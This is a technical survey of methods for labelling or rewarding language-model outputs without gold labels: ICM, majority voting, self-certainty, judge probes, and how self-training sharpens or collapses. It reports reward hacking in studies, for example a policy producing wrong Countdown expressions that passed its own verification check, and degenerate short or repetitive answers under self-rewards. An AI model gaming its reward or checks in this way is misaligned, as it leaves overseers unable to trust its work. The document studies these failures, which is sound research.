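$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P(D)-\sum_i\sum_j c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j)$$

Here *c* is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between the two parts. For preference pairs, the only rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

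Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table adds made-up probabilities and sets α to 50, the team's starting value. For simplicity, all four labels in each row have the same probability given the other three.

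| Labels for 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so the last row has four contradictions. Among the consistent labellings, the sensible one in the first row wins. The second row reverses every label and still follows a single rule, so it beats the third, which mixes two rules. But the last row has the best score of all, because a penalty of 4 is small next to a predictability multiplied by 50. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

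1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw another example, with a preference for those that share a consistency rule with examples already in the set. The draw can also return to an example that has a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try all consistent combinations for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
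5. Accept the change if *U* rises. If *U* changes by a negative amount Δ, accept it with probability *e*^(Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck early. On the first iteration, the team's settings give a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. By the hundredth iteration, that chance is 6%.

### Results against gold and human labels

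Wen and colleagues took Llama 3 models trained only to predict text and fine-tuned them on labels from different sources. The tasks were checking maths solutions (GSM8K), checking answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). The table gives test accuracy in percent. The CCS column comes from probes, not fine-tuning.

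| Task | ICM | Gold labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

Alpaca is the task closest to preference labelling. Its training labels came from one crowd annotator per pair, while its test labels were the majority vote of four, so the human labels that ICM beat were fairly noisy. CCS was barely better than guessing on Alpaca, even though the reported figure is its best result over all layers and both readings of the probe.

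The team also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs for a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The usual version can't label that many because all the examples must fit in one prompt, so they split the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on all parts but one, and used it to relabel the part left out. The reward model scored 0.79 on RewardBench. It beat one trained on 512 high-quality human labels by 6%, but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 such labels. On two difficult subsets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66.

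One assistant was then trained against the ICM reward model and another against the human-label reward model. They scored the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the comparison does not measure human preferences.

ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the pretrained model. To show this, the team built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, although the sun rule is perfectly consistent. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues' summary for Anthropic's blog, adds that people still have to supply the task description or principles, because the method gives limited control over the resulting model.

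### Attempts to reproduce it in 2026

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, could not reproduce ICM's labels with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required gold labels to measure accuracy. The ICM team confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers had reported similar trouble. Fabien Roger is an author of both papers. The ICM paper reports a successful replication by a co-author on a different model.

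They also found a possible leak on TruthfulQA, where the consistency rule used the answer key to determine which responses to a question must have the same label. If one response was obviously false, the rule could supply the correct label for others that the model was unsure about. This may have inflated ICM's 90.9%.

Methods that need less computation came close to ICM on the same datasets. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label came within one percentage point of showing it several with gold labels. Fine-tuning the model on its own first guesses, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as using gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K. Results on these datasets are therefore little evidence of whether mutual predictability is worth the extra computation, which grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors.

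The advantage of gold labels also grows with more data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points, while the simpler methods gained much less or collapsed. The same post suggests that large training runs on gold labels teach the model something new, and that its own labels can't do this. The team did not test ICM at that size.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had more success with ICM, though Feng also worked on the original method, so this is not a fully independent test. They used ICM to label examples of what a particular group would say or prefer, then put those examples in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on new pairs of responses was 78.7% with ICM labels and 79.2% with gold labels. Results with the two kinds of labels were also within a point of each other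 on two sets of survey questions. For some groups, including Nigerians and Russians, adding examples to the prompt did not improve results, and for Brazilians it made them worse. With the much smaller OLMo-3-7B, ICM examples lowered performance on three of four datasets.

Mahbub and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. ICM's labels did better on all four datasets, by about eight points on the surveys. Random errors obscure the rule the examples share, while ICM's errors probably leave it intact. This helps when the rule is close to the right one, but otherwise coherent examples should teach the wrong rule more effectively.

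### Whether a consistent labelling is a true one

In the running example, calling 42 correct and the other answers wrong is consistent, and so is calling 40 correct and the others wrong. Consistency constrains preference labels even less. For 20 unrelated pairs, each shown in both orders, the rule against contradictions allows 2²⁰ labellings, or about a million, so the method has to use mutual predictability to choose among them.

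Suppose a labeller always prefers the shorter answer. Its choice does not change when the two answers swap positions, and its preferences never form a cycle. Given enough examples, a model could predict each label from the others almost perfectly. But on a dataset where length is unrelated to quality, about half of the labels would be wrong, and checking their consistency would not reveal the errors.

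Whether ICM would settle on such a rule depends on how natural the rule is under the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalises this by defining coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. Maximising coherence then means choosing the behaviours with the shortest description under the pretrained model. The paper argues that this model is the best available guide when supervised labels don't determine the answer. But a common misconception could also have a short description under a model trained on human writing.

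Canavan and colleagues found real cases of this problem. They used short political statements that had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, every method except an ensemble of probes produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. In another test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two maths solutions. Adding to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points.

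In place of ICM, these tests used a method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. They used it because earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. ICM might be less affected by some of these distractions, but nothing in its score favours truth over a more salient rule.

The methods were also overconfident about questions without a correct answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value statements, their scores were nearly as spread out for the political statements as for the maths solutions, so a developer could not use the scores to discard pairs on which people simply disagree. A third problem is training data in which nearly all statements are true. This matters less for preferences, because showing each pair in both orders makes exactly half of the statements true.

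### Reading a judge's activations with gold labels

Gold labels can specify which concept a probe should detect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares probes trained on the activations of 50 open-weight judges with the judges' own verdict-token probabilities. The table shows average agreement with human labels, in percent. "Length alone" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

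| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the worse answer in each pair looks better on the surface. The judges did worse than chance on these pairs, while a probe on the same judges' activations was right on more than four in five. But length alone predicts the better answer almost as well, so the probe may have learned mostly that short answers win on this benchmark. After the influence of length and other surface features was removed, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels, so the activations contained some information about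 quality that the judges' verdicts didn't reflect.

Where length didn't predict the human label, the probe did little or no better than averaging the verdict probabilities. On JudgeBench, where correctness matters most, the difference was 0.3 points. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone predicts at least about 75% of the labels. Checking this requires some gold labels. Because a probe returns a continuous score, it can also rank pairs on which the printed verdict is a tie.

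Across six judges and four benchmarks, the probes averaged 68.2% with 256 gold labels for each combination of judge and benchmark. Averaging the verdict probabilities over both orders gave 60.0%, and warning the judge about length and position in the prompt gave 61.7%. With 3,349 gold labels, a probe on a 24-billion-parameter judge scored 75.3%, compared with 70.0% for the judge's verdicts. Probes fitted to other judges and applied to a new one gained 8 points on LLMBar but lost 1 on JudgeBench and 3 on RewardBench 2.

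The team also trained small policies with DPO on the different labels. On LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy chose the better answer in 46.3% of test pairs after training on verdict labels, 78.7% after training on probe labels and 82.5% after training on gold labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and a policy could have scored about as well by learning to prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, probe labels improved on verdict labels by only 1 to 3 points.

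*Auditing the Judge* tested a similar idea on single maths answers, using three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It trained a probe on answers marked right or wrong, with input from the judge's attention heads, which move information between tokens. It compared the probe's scores with the judge's rescaled probability of "yes". When people could review only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe's scores caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors, with a median of 7.4. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the median gain is about 15 more errors found among the 50 answers reviewed. A developer could use the same scores to prefer one answer over another, but the study didn't test pairs.

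Moving a probe from GSM8K to the harder MATH problems, or back, made it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones for every model. The models' numerical precision and the limit on answer length changed too, so the new problems may not be the only cause. It is also unclear from the training labels whether the probe has learned the truth or the judge's belief. A judge usually believes that correct answers are correct, so either kind of probe would fit the labels about equally well, but the two would differ on questions the judge gets wrong.

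## How the signals compare on the same problems

A developer without gold labels has to choose between a model judge, answer agreement and token probabilities, or combine them. Accuracy figures from separate studies are a poor guide, because any signal looks better on easier questions or with a stronger model. A fair comparison applies the signals to the same questions.

### Picking the better answer

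Prasad and colleagues compared vote counts with ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, using gold labels to check which ranked pairs of answers more accurately. On GSM8K, MATH and ZebraLogic, ArmoRM ranked a wrong answer above a right one more often than the votes did, while the votes produced more ties. A tied pair has a weight of zero, so it does less harm than one ranked in the wrong order.

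ArmoRM's training data included the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, which should have helped it on those two benchmarks. The logic puzzles in ZebraLogic were outside its training distribution, and there votes ordered 12.3% more pairs correctly than ArmoRM did.

Kang, Zhao and Song compared votes with confidence in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. They sampled 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, ignored those without a readable final answer, and picked either the most frequent answer or the one with the highest self-certainty. The table shows how often the pick was correct, in percent, with the first 8 samples and with all 64:

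| Pick | GSM8K, 8 | GSM8K, 64 | MATH, 8 | MATH, 64 | CRUXEval-O, 8 | CRUXEval-O, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 82.1 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Highest self-certainty | 87.3 | 88.9 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Most frequent answer | 89.4 | 91.0 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 47.6 | 50.4 |

Confidence was better than no signal, but it did worse than voting in every comparison, and voting's lead on MATH grew from 4.0 to 6.7 points with more samples. This is probably because extra samples make the vote count more precise but also give wrong answers more chances to get an unusually high confidence score.

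Other confidence measures did worse than self-certainty on LiveBench-Math, a set of maths problems published after the model's release. They stopped improving or declined beyond 16 samples, and they tended to favour longer answers. The mean log-probability also gave high scores to responses that never reached an answer, often because they repeated themselves.

Confidence is more useful where voting doesn't work. On programming tasks, every sample was different, so Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with universal self-consistency, in which the model picks the most consistent sample. With Llama, universal self-consistency did worse than writing one program with the most likely token at each step. With the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it beat that baseline, but self-certainty did better still.

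*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang et al., 2025) compares all three kinds of signal. Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight answers per question, and the team picked one by the model's written assessment of their quality, by a vote among the answers, or by P(True). The questions included multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge and Game of 24 problems, which ask for a way to make 24 from four whole numbers.

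| Pick | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH, hardest level | CRUXEval-O | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 84.2 | 84.5 | 32.4 | 22.6 | 34.8 | 7.2 |
| Written self-assessment | 85.7 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 22.1 | 34.7 | 13.2 |
| Votes | 89.6 | 86.6 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 46.1 | 15.3 |
| P(True) | 89.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 | 25.2 | 41.0 | 21.0 |

Votes and P(True) scored within half a point of each other on the first four tasks, a difference too small to rank them. Votes did 5 points better on predicting a program's output, and P(True) did almost 6 points better on Game of 24. P(True) may have done better there because a solution can be written in several ways, which could split the vote, while checking a proposed solution takes only a short calculation.

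The written self-assessment did worse than votes on all six tasks. It came from the same model as P(True), but the model rated general quality, such as expert-level knowledge, and the method used that written score instead of a probability. A stronger, separate judge might well have done better than both votes and P(True).

*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) uses the mean probability of the tokens in the final answer as a reward, and reports that this outperforms other reward methods on tasks with a definite answer. That result is compatible with Bahuguna's results on GPQA if mean token probability mostly separates easy questions from hard ones.

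Asking a judge the same question several times also produces votes. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the majority of five verdicts with a probe on the same judge's activations. The probe did better only where surface features such as length predicted the human choice, as it had in their comparison with averaged verdict probabilities. Policies trained with DPO on probe labels beat those trained on verdict labels in four of five comparisons and tied in the other.

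### Training on each signal

The signal that picks the best answer may not be the best one to train on, because the number of usable pairs also matters. Prasad and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs from each source. On GSM8K, one round with about 5,500 pairs from the reward model brought accuracy to 48.7%. About 5,300 pairs from votes brought it to 61.0%, or 58.5% without weighting by vote margin. The pair counts were nearly equal, so most of the gap must come from differences in the chosen and rejected answers.

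The results on MATH were much closer. ArmoRM could label almost every problem, so it produced about 6,400 pairs in the first round. Votes produced 1,800, including pairs from newly written problems. The reward model was slightly ahead after that round, but votes led by 19.7% to 18.1% after the second. On ZebraLogic, one round with the reward model lowered the share of solved puzzles from 11.6% to 11.3%, while one round with votes raised it to 17.0%.

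Votes say nothing about the reasoning behind an answer. In an example from Jang and colleagues, a model correctly answers that water freezes at 0 °C, but reaches that answer by claiming that the other options, including 32 °C, are boiling points. Their method, CORE-PO, therefore asks the model two questions, whether the reasoning is correct and whether the answer is correct given the reasoning, and multiplies the two probabilities:

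$$C(r,a\mid x)=P(\text{reasoning true}\mid x,r)\times P(\text{answer true}\mid x,r,a)$$

Here *r* is the reasoning and *a* is the final answer. Values of 0.9 for the reasoning and 0.95 for the answer give a score of 0.86. If the value for the reasoning is 0.5, the score is only 0.50 even when the value for the answer is 0.99. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer with the higher score.

This table gives the accuracy of the trained Llama model when it writes a single answer. The training questions came from the first four sets, so the last two test whether the gains carry over to other tasks.

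| Training signal | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH, hardest level | CRUXEval-O | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 84.5 | 32.4 | 22.6 | 34.8 | 7.2 |
| Written self-assessment | 85.2 | 86.2 | 34.3 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Votes | 85.7 | 86.0 | 33.7 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 8.3 |
| P(True) for reasoning and answer | 86.8 | 87.5 | 35.5 | 24.6 | 47.1 | 18.8 |

P(True) did best on five of the six tasks, though it usually differed from votes by less than two points. The exception is Game of 24, where P(True) led by more than 10 points. The GPQA figures are less informative than they look because the training questions are a subset of the test questions.

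Like votes, gold answers don't check the reasoning. After training on ARC-Challenge with gold answers, the model got 87.4% of answers right, but o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, judged only 73.6% of its reasoning correct. Adding P(True) for the reasoning raised these figures to 88.3% and 81.9%, so a model's confidence can help even when gold answers are available.

He et al. used the Countdown task, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The task favours self-checking because finding an expression takes some search, but checking one takes a single calculation. They trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3 on 4,000 problems. The reward was the model's own verdict on its expression, the mean log-probability of its answer, or whether the expression was actually correct.

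Both models reached higher accuracy with their own verdicts than with the log-probability reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy found wrong expressions that passed the check. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. He and colleagues interpret this as resistance to reward hacking, but a yes-or-no reward whose accuracy is known only to exceed 50% may still often be wrong.

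The wording of the verification prompt also mattered. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-trained version learned with both, rising from just over 60% to over 80%. The paper also mentions a ground-truth scoring function when describing the rewards, but this was presumably used only for the comparison run and the measurements. A program could have checked every expression exactly, so the experiment is mainly relevant to tasks that are easy for a model to check but hard for a program.

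### Combining signals

Averaging the confidence of all samples that share a final answer, then picking the answer with the highest average, is an obvious but poor way to combine votes and confidence. On MATH, Kang and colleagues got 46.9% with 8 samples and 32.9% with 64 this way, compared with 63.4% for plain voting with 64 samples. The average doesn't depend on how many samples reached an answer, so a single high-confidence sample can beat an answer that came up 40 times.

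Their better method borrows from the Borda count, a voting system based on ranks. It sorts the *N* samples by self-certainty, and the sample at rank *r* gives its final answer this many votes:

$$v(r)=(N-r+1)^p$$

With *p* = 0, every sample has one vote. As *p* grows, the most confident sample counts for more, until it alone determines the answer. At *p* = 1.2, accuracy on MATH with 64 samples was 64.1%, less than a point above plain voting, and the average gain over four datasets was 0.4 points. At *p* = 2, accuracy on MATH fell to 60.0%. Choosing *p* well requires labelled questions, so a developer without any might as well use plain voting.

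Larger gains are possible when the second signal comes from another model. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a process reward model, GenPRM-7B, which grades the steps of a solution as well as its result. GenPRM-7B writes a critique, then gives each paragraph a probability of being correct. The solution's score is the harmonic mean of the lowest paragraph probability and the probability from an overall verdict, so a single bad step lowers it sharply. For example, a solution with one paragraph at 0.2 and an overall verdict of 0.9 scores 0.33.

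The method normalises these scores and the self-certainty scores separately within each group of answers, then adds them, with a weight on self-certainty. The team trained for six passes over the data and tested the final models. The figures are accuracy in percent. Minerva is another set of maths problems.

| Reward | 3B: GSM8K | 3B: MATH-500 | 3B: Minerva | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH-500 | 7B: Minerva |
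|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| Process reward model | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Both | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
| Gold answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |

Ghimire and colleagues report an average gain of about 34% over self-certainty alone. This is the average of a gain of 54 percentage points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. The larger model's gain is the fairer estimate because the smaller model's self-certainty run had collapsed.

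Much of the benefit of combining the rewards probably came from keeping the answers in the right format. With the process reward model alone, the student gradually stopped putting its final answer in the box where the grading program looks for it, so the program marked correct solutions wrong. Adding self-certainty kept the student using the box. Format may also explain why the larger model scored only 67.9% on GSM8K after training on gold answers, well below the smaller one.

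The combination needs a 7-billion-parameter model to write a critique of every sampled answer throughout training. It also can't be much more reliable than that model, and training such a model usually takes labelled solutions.

A formal proof is a stronger check. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) selects the most frequent answer to each question, then uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to decide whether that answer earns a reward. Each question therefore needs only one check. In the running example, a successful proof of 42 would give the five matching samples a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0.

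If the proof fails, the method lowers the reward for the most frequent answer and gives the highest reward to the next most common one. With its penalty setting at 1, each 42 would get −0.23, each 40 would get 0.49 and the 36 would get 0.18. This helps if 42 is wrong. But the proof of a correct answer can also fail, because the system translated the question badly into formal language or ran out of time, and training would then push the model away from that answer.

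The paper reports that its method gives better maths results than votes, confidence rewards or a model judge on three small models, and that its single-answer accuracy is comparable to that of training on gold answers. The method works only for questions that the system can express formally.

### The eight answers under three signals

The running example can now have all three signals. The judge scores and confidence values here are invented, but each pattern is one that the research has found:

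| Sample | Final answer | Votes | Judge's mean score | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 5 | 8.1 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 42 | 5 | 7.6 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 42 | 5 | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 42 | 5 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 42 | 5 | 5.8 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 2 | 8.6 | 20.1 |
| 7 | 40 | 2 | 6.1 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 36 | 1 | 4.0 | 21.3 |

Sample 6 is well presented and contains a mistake that the judge would make too. Sample 8 consists mostly of stock phrases, so its tokens are easy to predict. A developer who pairs the best sample with the worst would label one of samples 1 to 5 as better than sample 8 using votes, sample 6 as better than sample 8 using the judge, and sample 8 as better than sample 7 using confidence. If 42 is correct, only the pair from votes contains a right answer and a wrong one.

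Averaging self-certainty by final answer would pick 36, because its single sample has the highest value. A Borda count with *p* = 1 gives 22 votes to the answer 42, 8 votes to 36 and 6 votes to 40, so 42 still wins, but 40 replaces 36 as the answer with the fewest votes.

Suppose the developer instead labels every pair whose final answers differ. If 42 is correct, 15 of the 17 pairs contain one right answer. Votes rank the right answer higher in all 15, the judge in 9 and confidence in 7. Keeping only the pairs on which votes and the judge agree leaves 9 of the 15. Votes had already labeled all 15 correctly, so the filter loses data without improving accuracy.

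If 40 is correct, 12 pairs contain one right answer, and votes rank the right answer higher in only 2 of them. Requiring the judge to agree with the votes removes 6 of the 10 wrongly ranked pairs and keeps both correctly ranked ones, which raises label accuracy from 17% to 33%. The developer can't tell which case applies to a given question, so the filter's value depends on how often each occurs.

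### What agreement gains and what it costs

Suppose a vote, a judge and a confidence score each order 80% of pairs correctly. The table shows how many pairs remain if two or all three must agree, and how many of those have the right label. The last two columns use the error correlation of 0.4 from the earlier example with three judges.

| Signals that must agree | Independent: kept | Independent: right | Correlated: kept | Correlated: right |
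|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Two | 68% | 94.1% | 81% | 87.1% |
| Three | 52% | 98.5% | 71% | 88.1% |

With correlated errors, adding the second signal raises accuracy by 7 points and removes 19% of the pairs. Adding the third raises accuracy by one more point and removes another 10%. The correlation figure comes from judges, and it could be higher for three signals from one model, since the model's votes, self-assessments and confidence all depend on the same knowledge. A second model or an outside check is therefore likely to improve accuracy more than a third signal from the same model.

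Keeping only the pairs on which the signals agree tends to remove hard questions, so the filtered set contains more of what the model can already do. Filtering can also leave too few pairs to train on, as probably happened with Prasad and colleagues' strictest vote threshold. Agreement filters suit a developer with many more prompts than the training run needs.

A filter that includes confidence also needs checking after each round of training. Xie and colleagues found that DPO made Qwen3-4B's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on GSM8K. That result may exaggerate the danger, because the rejected answer in each of their GSM8K pairs was an empty string. Such pairs teach a model to prefer answering to not answering, but show it no wrong solutions.

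### Which source suits which task

The table lists the extra model calls needed for eight existing answers. A judge needs 8 calls to score the answers separately or 56 to compare them in pairs. An asterisk marks an entry based on argument rather than measurement.

| Task | Source | Needs | Extra calls | Gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short checkable answer | Judge | Ability to solve the problem | 8 or 56 | Mistakes it would make itself |
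| Short checkable answer | Votes | A program that reads final answers | 0 | Mistakes that most samples share |
| Short checkable answer | Confidence | Token probabilities | 0, or 8 for P(True) | Wrong answers stated with certainty |
| Proof or long reasoning | Judge | Ability to follow every step* | 8 or 56 | Weak solutions, which some judges score near the maximum |
| Proof or long reasoning | Votes | A final answer to compare | 0 | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer |
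| Proof or long reasoning | Confidence | P(True) for reasoning and answer | 16 | False steps that the model believes* |
| Code | Judge | Ability to trace the program* | 8 or 56 | Bugs that appear only when the program runs* |
| Code | Votes | Test inputs, to compare outputs* | 0 | Bugs that most samples share* |
| Code | Confidence | Token probabilities | 0 | Wrong programs, which also gain confidence in training |
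| Open-ended writing | Judge | Clear criteria | 8 or 56 | Order, length and familiar style |
| Open-ended writing | Votes | A measure of similar meaning | 0, or 1 if a model picks | Excellent but unusual answers* |
| Open-ended writing | Confidence | Token probabilities | 0 | Specific names, numbers and details* |
| Matters of value | Judge | A statement of whose values count* | 8 or 56 | Views that its training made unfamiliar* |
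| Matters of value | Votes | A fixed list of positions* | 0 | Minority views* |
| Matters of value | Confidence | Token probabilities | 0 | Unfamiliar opinions, treated as errors* |

For short answers, a developer can start with votes, which need no model calls beyond the sampling, and use a judge mainly when the vote is close. This misses cases where a large majority of samples agree on a wrong answer, so it also helps to have the judge check a few lopsided votes. For code, running the programs is usually better than any of the three sources, even if the only available tests are incomplete.

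There is much less evidence for writing tasks. Semantic voting beat self-judging, but only in tests with small models. On matters of value, a vote among samples measures which opinion the model expresses most often, and a confidence score measures how readily the model expresses that opinion. Neither can replace asking the people whose preferences the labels are meant to represent.

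## What training on a model's own labels does to it

A model's own labels may rank answers well before training but badly later, because each update changes the model that produces the next labels. An answer key avoids this problem because it never rewards a wrong answer, however often the model gives one. When the model's own votes or confidence set the reward, an answer becomes more likely to be rewarded as it becomes more common. Training then concentrates probability on the answers the model was already likely to give, which researchers call sharpening.

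### Why the leading answer keeps growing

He and colleagues derived sharpening for the majority reward in *TTRL*. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each sample's old probability by *e* to the power *r*/β and rescales. The majority reward is either 1 or 0, so that factor is *e* to the power 1/β for samples with the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer has a total probability of *p* before the update and *p*′ after it, its odds change as follows:

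$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the running example, 42 has a share of 0.625. With β = 1, each idealized update multiplies its odds by 2.72:

| Updates | Odds of 42 | Share of 42 | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 33.5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The calculation never uses the correct answer. If the correct answer is 42, the model ends up right almost every time. If it is 40, the model's accuracy falls from 25% to 2%.

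The paper's theorem is that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes during training and every update raises its probability. The proof also needs each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update, because ever smaller steps could stall before the share reaches 1. The theorem's convergence rate, at which the combined share of all other answers is multiplied by about *e* to the power −1/β per update, applies only when every update reaches the ideal.

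In the limit, solutions that reach the winning answer keep their original relative probabilities. If a flawed derivation of 42 was twice as likely as a sound one before training, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

The derivation measures the penalty from the policy just before each update. If the penalty were measured from the original model instead, the odds could grow by the factor only once, and the share of 42 would stop at 0.82. That limit is very loose in practice. He et al. trained without a penalty by default, and when they tried one, they set its strength to 0.005, which makes the factor *e*²⁰⁰.

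They checked both assumptions on four maths problems, training on each problem separately with 1,024 samples per update. The leading answers started with shares of 7% to 15%, reached 98.5% to 99.8% within 50 updates and never lost the lead. But normal training uses far fewer samples, often eight. An answer with a share of 7% is missing from more than half of all groups of eight, so another answer can easily win the first few votes.

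The argument is less complete for the other rewards. He and colleagues only sketch a proof for those that rise with the probability of the model's own output, such as sequence probability. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because probable and improbable answers can both come from distributions far from uniform.

### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes and another on gold answers, using DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the copy trained on votes matched or beat the other on three competition benchmarks. Then its accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising, and the share of individual rewards that agreed with the gold answers fell too.

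The team varied four training settings to find out whether better engineering would prevent this:

- **Samples per question.** Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. More samples make a vote more reliable, but they also make the push towards the winner more consistent, so sharpening goes faster.
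- **Updates per batch.** Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates led to collapse within 20 steps. By the later updates, the policy had already moved away from the one that produced the votes.
- **Penalty.** A penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic.
- **Sampling temperature.** Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the labels unstable early on. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer, but the best accuracy it reached was lower than at 1.0.

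With the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that tuning affects when collapse happens but does not prevent it.

That conclusion is well supported for majority votes, but "always" is too strong for the experiments as a whole. Nearly all settings degraded, and the exceptions were runs with self-certainty, which stayed stable but hardly improved. Most tuning runs lasted only one pass, so we don't know what would have happened later.

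In a more extreme test, the team collected eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, used those votes to fix the rewards, and made 1,024 updates without voting again. The majority reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. Collapse therefore does not require fresh votes, because enough training on a fixed set destroyed the model's ability to solve other problems.

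### Each reward fails in its own way

Training on sequence probability made answers shorter and shorter, while training on token entropy or mean log-probability made the model repeat itself. Both failures follow from the reward formulas. A developer can spot them without an answer key by tracking answer length and reading a few answers.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Voting depends only on the final answer, so padding and repetition don't increase the reward. This makes its failure harder to notice, because the main visible sign is growing agreement among samples, which also occurs when training succeeds.

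Self-certainty was less safe in experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Ghimire and colleagues, where accuracy eventually fell sharply. He and colleagues compared the five rewards over only one pass and on one small model, so their comparison is weak evidence that self-certainty is generally stable.

### What happens to a single problem

Accuracy on a benchmark can rise because training corrects mistakes or because the model gives its usual answers more consistently. To separate these causes, He et al. trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 passes, with mean log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether the model answered correctly when it always chose the most likely token.

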